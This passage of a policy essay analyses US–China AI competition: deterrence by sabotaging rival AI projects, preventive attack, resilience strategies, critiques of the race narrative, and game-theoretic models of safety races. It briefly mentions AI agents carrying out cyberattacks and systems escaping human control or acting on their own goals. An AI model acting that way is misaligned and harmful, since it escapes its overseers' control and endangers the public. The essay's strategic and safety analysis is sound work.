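Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make governments accept them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Chip factories and data centres are much easier to monitor than research progress, but a limit on them would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

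Fear of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Those leaders might also fail to see how much superintelligence mattered. Hendrycks and Khoja think this unlikely, because security services spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at stake.

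The RAND researchers were most worried that each government would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and attack too soon, and they called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are partly right, since China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence even if nobody had thought of MAIM. But they also expect countries to become more accepting of sabotage against AI projects, which could make a mistaken attack easier to order.

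Delaney later estimated how likely this kind of deterrence was to work, assuming the United States was in the lead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would work. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. The strategy is meant to keep the peace, so it would have failed in all of these cases, even though some would not end in war.

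### Preventive attack and Taiwan

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to weaken a rival before an expected conflict, or to remove a threat altogether. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, calls this the most relevant path from an AI race to war. The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash wrote a 2025 paper on the risks of such attacks. Citing them, Mueller adds that the leading country might also attack, to preserve its advantage after reaching AGI.

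He does not assume that China would attack. China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal what they learned and put it to better use. Bombing American laboratories would then be self-defeating. Burdette and Mueller also co-wrote a 2025 article called "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Mueller is optimistic because he thinks deterrence usually works, since leaders rarely take large risks knowingly. He worries more about small or secret attacks, which seem safer to the attacker but can escalate.

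This example uses invented numbers to show how a government might decide whether to attack. Suppose China expects a harm of 50 if the United States gets too far ahead. An attack has a 60% chance of preventing that harm, but would itself do China a harm of 20, including the risk of retaliation. The attack would reduce the expected harm by 30, which is more than the 20 it would cause, so China attacks. The table shows how that decision changes with the circumstances.

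| Situation | Expected harm to China without an attack | Chance that an attack works | Value of attacking | Cost of attacking | Does China attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The United States protects its data centres | 50 | 30% | 15 | 20 | No |
| China could cope with coming second | 30 | 60% | 18 | 20 | No |
| The United States makes a believable threat of retaliation | 50 | 60% | 30 | 40 | No |
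| China uses a cheap, secret cyberattack on protected targets | 50 | 10% | 5 | 2 | Yes |

The last row illustrates Mueller's emphasis that protection discourages an attack only if the attack requires substantial resources. Some ways of attacking AI require very few. If the attacker also expects to remain anonymous, threats of retaliation do not help much. Being able to trace an attack is therefore valuable, and it does not threaten anyone.

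Much depends on how bad a government thinks it would be to come second. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. How seriously they considered destabilising responses depended partly on how much they thought the first country would gain.

A conflict over Taiwan could make an attack on AI more likely, even if the dispute had nothing to do with AI. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to gain leverage or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already at war.

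Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese blockade could deprive American developers of new ones without a strike on American soil. The effect would be slow, because existing data centres would keep running. A blockade could matter a great deal if transformative AI were five years away but would do little if it were six months away. To use a blockade against American AI, China would therefore have to act long before it could be sure of the danger.

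### Riding out the race

If the first country to build AGI wins everything, fear of disaster may not hold anyone back. An article from the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Each then has a reason to deploy a system before it is ready. One way to avoid this is to make coming second less dangerous.

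That is part of the purpose of the strategy proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however long that takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

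The case for deterrence draws on the Cold War. In the 1950s, bombers were parked at a few airfields, which made a surprise attack tempting because it might destroy most of the other side's force. Once both sides had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, enough would survive a first strike to retaliate, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this lesson, because it depends on each side being able to cripple the other's AI, while nuclear peace depended on neither being able to disarm the other.

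Mueller had earlier listed what an attacker might target, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, the electricity grid, the models themselves and the people who build them. Each needs a different kind of protection. A data centre might need missile defences, while a researcher might need protection from assassins or people offering bribes. Some sites can be hidden. Spare capacity, including in allied countries, would let work continue after an attack, so no single site would be indispensable.

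In the example above, protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, and preparing for new weapons makes coming second less harmful. Suppose China developed a cyberweapon that could black out American cities. Coming second would be a catastrophe if the blackout lasted a month, but an expensive nuisance if power companies could restore the supply in a day. With that ability to recover, the United States would have less reason to race or to attack Chinese laboratories.

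However, American resilience does not make China less afraid of coming second. Because the United States is ahead, China is more likely to consider an attack out of fear. That fear depends partly on China's own defences, and the United States can influence that fear only indirectly. Mueller advises American officials not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, though he concedes that companies seeking investors will exaggerate it. Mazarr would add a formal American promise not to attack Chinese AI projects, ideally matched by China. His version, Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind.

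Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. He thought the first serious incidents involving advanced AI might be months away, and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 fit that forecast. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fits less well with a gradual transition, although it is far from a sudden leap.

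A sudden leap in AI capabilities would be the hardest case for the Rideout strategy. A missile silo protects against a weapon whose power its builders can estimate, but an intelligence explosion might produce new kinds of attack faster than anyone could prepare for them. Resilience would also be worth much less if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which is a separate dispute. The strategy also does not slow developers down. Good defences might contain a moderately capable system that escaped human control, but are unlikely to contain a superintelligence.

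Protection is also expensive, and the country has to pay for most of it before knowing whether an attack will come. Much of the American AI industry belongs to private companies, which may not want to duplicate equipment or slow down their work. An attacker can look for whatever those companies leave unprotected. Another RAND paper offers a commercial reason for companies to adopt protections. If damaging AI incidents become common, the ability to deal with them may be a competitive advantage.

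Rideout and MAIM also conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a country that hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate as making a bid for dominance. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI from attack pose little threat to anyone. Better backup power for hospitals should not alarm China, but moving the largest American training centre inside a mountain might. If the United States followed Rideout while China reasoned according to MAIM, China could attack in response to measures meant to prevent an attack.

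### If the window is only a few years

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that hardening data centres against a determined state will take years. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, most data centres will still be vulnerable to sabotage then. MAIM depends on that vulnerability, and security services could begin preparing sabotage without a treaty.

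The two governments would still have to tell each other which kinds of research they would not tolerate, and each would need to believe the other. Delaney recommends that anyone who favours MAIM also support plans for limited action, so that leaders in a crisis have options between doing nothing and starting a war. The US government would need to know how far American companies had automated their research and be able to stop them. Otherwise a company could begin research that China had said it would not tolerate, without the president's knowledge, and China might treat that as a decision by the United States. The earlier limits that Abecassis prefers would have to start even sooner. If very little time is left, the chips for automated research may already be in use, so a limit on making new ones would come too late.

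Rideout assumes more time. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. If there is less time, the United States would have to start with measures it could finish quickly. It could repair known software flaws, keep protected copies of essential data, improve its ability to trace attacks, and have teams of officials and engineers look for the weak points an attacker would choose. Replacing large electrical transformers often takes more than a year, so it would have to order spares almost at once.

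Some preparations are useful under either strategy. Delaney lists research on verification and alignment, and closer government monitoring of American AI companies. The hotline with China for AI incidents could help both governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support for working on shared dangers. In its game model, rivals who meet only once sabotage each other, but adding risks such as misuse and misalignment can create conditions for cooperation.

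The two strategies disagree most about whether to harden the largest data centres. Hardening is also among the slowest measures, so a government with only two or three years would do better to begin with the quicker ones. Most of those would not make China feel less safe.

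## The case that there is no single race to win

Some strategists think the United States and China are competing in many ways at once, without a finish line, and that one could lead in models for decades while the other leads in robots. They therefore reject the assumption that one country will come first, which even efforts to make it safer to come second rely on. Bauschard asks people who want to "lead in AI" which capabilities they mean, by how much and for how long. A government that cannot answer may spend heavily on winning one contest while it loses others that matter more.

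### Several contests at once

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, made this case in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies have the best models and sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. When he wrote, American firms controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, but the two countries' best models were already almost equally good at everyday work such as summarising documents.

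In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races. In four of them, countries compete to invent the most capable AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid. Kahl thinks the United States is most likely to lose in industry, because someone still has to manufacture the drugs and missiles that AI designs. In the interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl said that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000.

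A country can also lose its lead in AI models before its military uses them. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in the United States and China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, that approving a model for sensitive American military work can take over 12 months. Planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, but the US military takes 12 months to approve a model and China's takes four. China's military would then be using an equally good model two months before America's. Faster approval would help, but some of the approval time is spent on tests that keep faulty models out of weapons.

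### Why the leader may not pull away

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that going faster can also speed up a rival. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

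Some knowledge is much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft, and in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and practical skills that nobody can pick up from a published paper. This suggests that a government can keep an advantage in chips far more easily than one in algorithms.

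Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to build a better model would keep its customers. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a business can switch to a cheaper model without persuading anyone else to follow. They still think an American lead is worth having, but they want the government to weigh the downsides of pursuing it, as it would for a new drug or a power plant, rather than assume the lead is valuable enough to outweigh them.

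### A marathon instead of a sprint

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a sprint to AGI, which would be over in a few years, with a "diffusion marathon". Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy. A country is good at it when both a laboratory in San Francisco and a small manufacturer in Iowa can use AI.

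Ding's evidence comes from earlier general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first electric dynamo. Other inventions, such as steam turbines, had to come first. To compete in such technologies, a country needs many people who can adapt them to particular jobs. (Roughly) Daily quotes his view that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter".

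People who agree that the contest is a marathon disagree about who is ahead. Kahl and Graylin think China is better at putting AI to work. Ding told senators in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by diffusion, the spread of new technology through an economy. He adds in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. According to Knowt's *The Innovation Fallacy*, a set of study notes on one of his earlier essays, 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China have at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference.

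Both sides could be right, because the use of robots and the use of cloud computing are measures of different things. A Chinese car maker might run a factory with hardly any workers while its small suppliers still keep their accounts on paper. But the disagreement matters for US policy, because the United States has to catch up in industry if Kahl is right, whereas if Ding is right, its first task is to avoid damaging an advantage it already has. Ding thinks the Trump administration has done much more to harm than to help America's ability to spread AI, even though in its AI Action Plan it recognises slow adoption as the main bottleneck.

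In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes judging the long-run competition by net benefits, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 100 and loses 40 ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10. On this view, safety measures help a country compete, so a government that wants to win has a reason to fund them. This calculation works only for accidents a country can recover from, so it helps little in deciding how much risk of losing control of a superintelligence to accept.

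### Hares before the stag

Graylin compares the contest to a stag hunt, the game behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. For Graylin, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are practical uses of AI. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares. By his count, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. He wants the United States to concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence jointly with China later, once both countries understand its dangers better.

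The stag hunt comparison is flawed because a lone hunter cannot catch the stag, while one country might be able to build superintelligence alone. If it can, trying alone may be very dangerous but not futile. Graylin therefore also needs to show that the first country to succeed would gain little. He argues that its advantage could vanish within weeks or months unless it immediately launched an all-out attack, and that the response to such an attack would be devastating. Anyone who expects the first country to gain a decisive strategic advantage would reject this argument.

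### Restraint as a grand strategy

A grand strategy is a state's theory of how to keep itself secure, including what it will defend, with which allies, and what it will give up to do so. Since the Cold War, the United States has mostly either tried to remain militarily supreme or worked through alliances and international institutions. Supporters of restraint argue that the country is already very safe, partly because of its nuclear weapons, and should fight less, avoid alliances that could draw it into wars, and rely more on trade and diplomacy. They would ask, for example, why American taxpayers should be mainly responsible for defending Europe.

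Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply this view to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They want the United States to lead in AI but do not think China's pursuit of AI dominance threatens American survival. They think a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger the United States. If a Chinese company sold more AI services in Africa than its American competitors, those competitors would lose business, but the United States would be no less safe.

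Lonergan and Jensen therefore care most about AI as a source of wealth. In 2025 Amazon alone invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, more than most countries spend on defence. The two writers want the government to encourage such investment and cut military costs by replacing some personnel with drones and software.

Taiwan is a problem for this strategy. Lonergan and Jensen accept that the United States cannot easily replace the expertise of chip makers there and in other countries. A government that wanted fewer military commitments would still have to decide whether to defend the island that makes its most important chips. Kahl proposes deterring an invasion with thousands of cheap drones, which would be compatible with a smaller army but would still involve the United States in the dispute.

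### What each would change

| | Kahl | Ding | Graylin | Lonergan and Jensen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Tax credits and grants for AI in industry, and retraining for displaced workers | Training for ordinary engineers, including at community colleges | More money for adapting to AI than for denying technology to China | A smaller military, and investment in data, compute and energy at home |
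| Allies and other countries | Government-backed finance to bring American AI to poorer countries | Recognition that American and Chinese firms build on each other's work | Safety talks with China and other countries | Looser partnerships between states, companies and investment funds |
| Adoption | Faster use in factories and security agencies | The main aim of national strategy | Open American models, with moderate safety rules to reassure the public | Lighter regulation, and more AI in the armed forces |
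| Chips | Strict export controls | Controls look worse the longer AI takes to matter | Controls limited to military and mass-casualty threats | Less punitive trade policy, to protect American access to supplies |

People who reject the idea of a single race still seem to disagree about export controls on chips. Kahl thinks Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is years behind Nvidia, and that the controls have given the United States time. He warned that Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China could help Chinese companies spread their cheaper AI. Graylin thinks the controls push China to build its own supply chain, though he concedes that they might give the United States time in a war. China can also retaliate. Lonergan and Jensen point out that it controls 98% of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in electronics, and processes 90% of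 rare earths.

Kahl and Ding have a similar dispute over selling AI abroad. Kahl fears that private companies will neglect countries such as Nigeria if they see too few paying customers, while China offers data centres, power and roads in one subsidised package. Chinese models may then censor information about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and surveillance data may flow back to Beijing. Ding agrees that surveillance is a concern but doubts that Chinese technology would make a democratic government repressive, noting that the internet did not make China democratic. If he is right, the case for subsidising American exports must rest more on trade and influence.

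### Who promoted the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and his colleagues argue that American companies that stood to gain did much to create and spread the story of a race with China. One of his co-authors presents much of their evidence in an article in Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators investigating a privacy scandal at Facebook that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

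Defence suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

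In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke conclude that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification.

This is good evidence that companies used fear of China to ask for things they wanted anyway. Free training data, for example, would save OpenAI money whatever China did. But the companies' warnings could still be true, because whether China is racing depends on what China does. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI helped start the alarm.

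There is also little evidence of how much the lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but rapid progress in AI would have been a reason to ask for more even if no company had mentioned China. Altman's claim did not persuade the official who heard it. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic used competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia said America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

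Some people who spread the idea of an AI race had no obvious commercial interest in it. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, write that Senator Chuck Schumer took up the phrase "Sputnik moment" within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Some of the idea's promoters have had second thoughts. Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on AI, later co-wrote an article urging Americans to stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

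Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing in it could make it real. There is a little direct evidence of this. The American AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the plan had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### If the window is short

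Ding's position depends most on slow progress. He accepts that self-improving AI might spread faster than electricity did, but he expects organisations to slow it down. He cites three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. A whole army or economy would take much longer to adjust. In May 2026, he joked that AGI was "always two years away from being two years away". METR's study of Anthropic, published months later, makes that dismissal harder to defend.

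Slow adoption would not hold back an intelligence explosion inside a single company. Electricity is a poor guide to such an explosion because dynamos could not design better dynamos.

Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to meet diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But self-improvement would not by itself close the gap. Suppose both countries' systems double in capability every three months, and the leader started six months earlier. The leader stays four times as capable for as long as this continues. If doubling took a year, the same lead would make it only about 1.4 times as capable. The follower catches up only if the leader slows down or the follower can copy its work.

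Even if superintelligence is close, Arbel and Tokson favour measured development and international agreements over a sprint, because they think building it before anyone can align it would be "collective suicide". In that case, their position is much the same as the case for agreeing not to race. Graylin's plan would fit such a short timeline less well, because it postpones joint work on superintelligence, perhaps until it is too late. Lonergan and Jensen allow that a large enough gap could endanger the United States, but they do not explain how a government would recognise one in time to respond. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, treats superintelligence within three to five years as uncertain, but says it would transform American strategy.

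Kahl's position would need the least revision. In November 2025 he thought AI acting on its own goals could become a serious concern within five years. He and Mitre want the government to watch the most advanced projects at home and in China, rehearse its response to a rogue system, and share information about AI incidents with Beijing. He does not expect either country to slow down, because both see AI as essential to their prosperity and security. With only two years left, a government could still run those exercises and start sharing information with Beijing, but most of the engineers it began training now would finish too late to help.

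## Does a closer race make disaster more likely?

Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such a race, in which competitors give up some safety to go faster. In the simplest model, a smaller lead always means more danger, but in several later models, two evenly matched competitors can be safer than a leader and a follower.

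### The basic model

In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

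In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes higher values of *e*, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap *D*, so it can take more precautions than the follower and still win. The follower has two options:

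- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake. To do so, it must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, which is then also its expected payoff.

The follower prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1, which matches the paper's formula. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *D*/*e*, or zero once the gap *D* is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

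With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by dropping its own safety level to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4).

| Gap | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
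| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A gap of 1 equals the lead a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions take 10 months, a 5-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and at *e* = 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. If they take 24 months, the same lead is a gap of about 0.21, and the chance of disaster is about 58%. Judging whether a lead is wide enough therefore requires an estimate of how long full precautions take.

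In the formula, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster as much as doubling the lead. A policy that holds a rival back can therefore increase the danger if it also raises enmity. For example, if export controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise slightly, from 60% to 62.5%.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about one another. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets µ as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to three cases.

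| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead does not know whether taking a risk would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team knows everything, the leader cuts precautions whenever the next team is close behind. The paper's abstract summarises this as more knowledge bringing more danger, but the last row of the table is an exception. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability, because a follower that can see it is behind is fairly content to let the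 leader win.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But it can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Merging the American teams into a single project would reduce the number, but it might also increase enmity with China, so it is unclear from the model whether the merger would be safer overall.

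### Adding luck

In the basic model, the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number called decisiveness, which measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. By their formula, a country whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e*, as in the basic model.

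Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because countries gain little by cutting corners when the winner is mostly decided by chance. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. If two countries learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they may drastically cut safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

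They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to find an idea that works. A narrow lead is therefore more dangerous if AI improves predictably as companies add compute than if the next advance depends on an unexpected discovery.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits this account. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take and was spending heavily and in secret. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change even if the model were wrong.

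False information can speed up a race, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, after building 40 intercontinental missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each country then benefits less from its own precautions, because the other might cause a disaster anyway. When neither country knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both countries choose half the safety level they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when they would otherwise have been completely safe.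 This version seems to fit AI better than the basic model, because a system that escapes control during testing can do harm whether or not its developer would have won.

### When a close race is safer

A country can also wait until it understands a technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The technology is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge. In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the follower still has a reasonable chance of winning.

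A simplified example shows why a follower may take more risk when it is further behind. The follower values winning at 0, a disaster at −1 and losing at −*e*. If it waits, the leader is sure to win safely. If it uses its less advanced technology now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Waiting is worth −*e*, and gambling is worth −0.1 − 0.5*e*, so the follower gambles if *e* is above 0.2. If it caught up, it might be able to use equally powerful technology with only a 1% risk of disaster, because it would understand the technology better.

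A follower much further behind might have only a 2% chance of winning and the same 10% risk of disaster. It would gamble only if *e* was above 0.83. The most dangerous rival may therefore be one that is losing but still has a chance. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. A policy that pushed China from level with the United States to slightly behind could increase the danger, even if a much wider gap would reduce it.

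In the basic model, the follower cannot win by luck and has no option to wait and learn more. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the gap between great powers and suggest that reducing enmity may be better. In their model, as in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity never makes the race safer.

They also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on holding back. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall danger by encouraging both states to go ahead. Larger improvements would avoid this, since nearly safe technology does little harm however often states use it.

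An experiment provides some evidence that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken one.

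These results came from exploratory analysis. The hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed, since players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. The effect of being behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The stronger finding is that people copied their opponent's recklessness, which would make any race more dangerous, whatever the gap.

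Evenly matched companies might also pause together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more capable company's AI has moved beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, a leader pauses to let safety research catch up, even though its rival is still advancing, and two evenly matched companies pause together unless they have already gone too far. If the danger is in between, each company does what it expects the other to do.

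Suppose safety research advances half as fast as the companies can, and profits grow by 20% a year if both race. The companies would be better off slowing to the pace of safety research once racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10% a year, but they might still race if each expected the other to. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and harder when companies work in secret, because one can build a large lead before its rival notices. Openness can therefore help when companies can respond to what they see, which they can't do in the basic model because they choose their precautions only once.

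### Why both might race

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) simplify the choice further. Two countries that start even each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate. Getting there first is worth *A*, and getting there second is worth *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first.

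If its rival is being careful, a country can accelerate to raise its chance of arriving first from one half to 1 − *x*. If that gain is worth more than the danger, that is, if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is worth less, the race is a coordination game, like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each country prefers to be careful if the other is.

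If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the loss from the danger is 10, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is 20, they can stay careful, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This conclusion assumes that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second country's haste added a further loss of 15, that country would do better to stay careful when its rival races, because its gain from racing would still be only 12.

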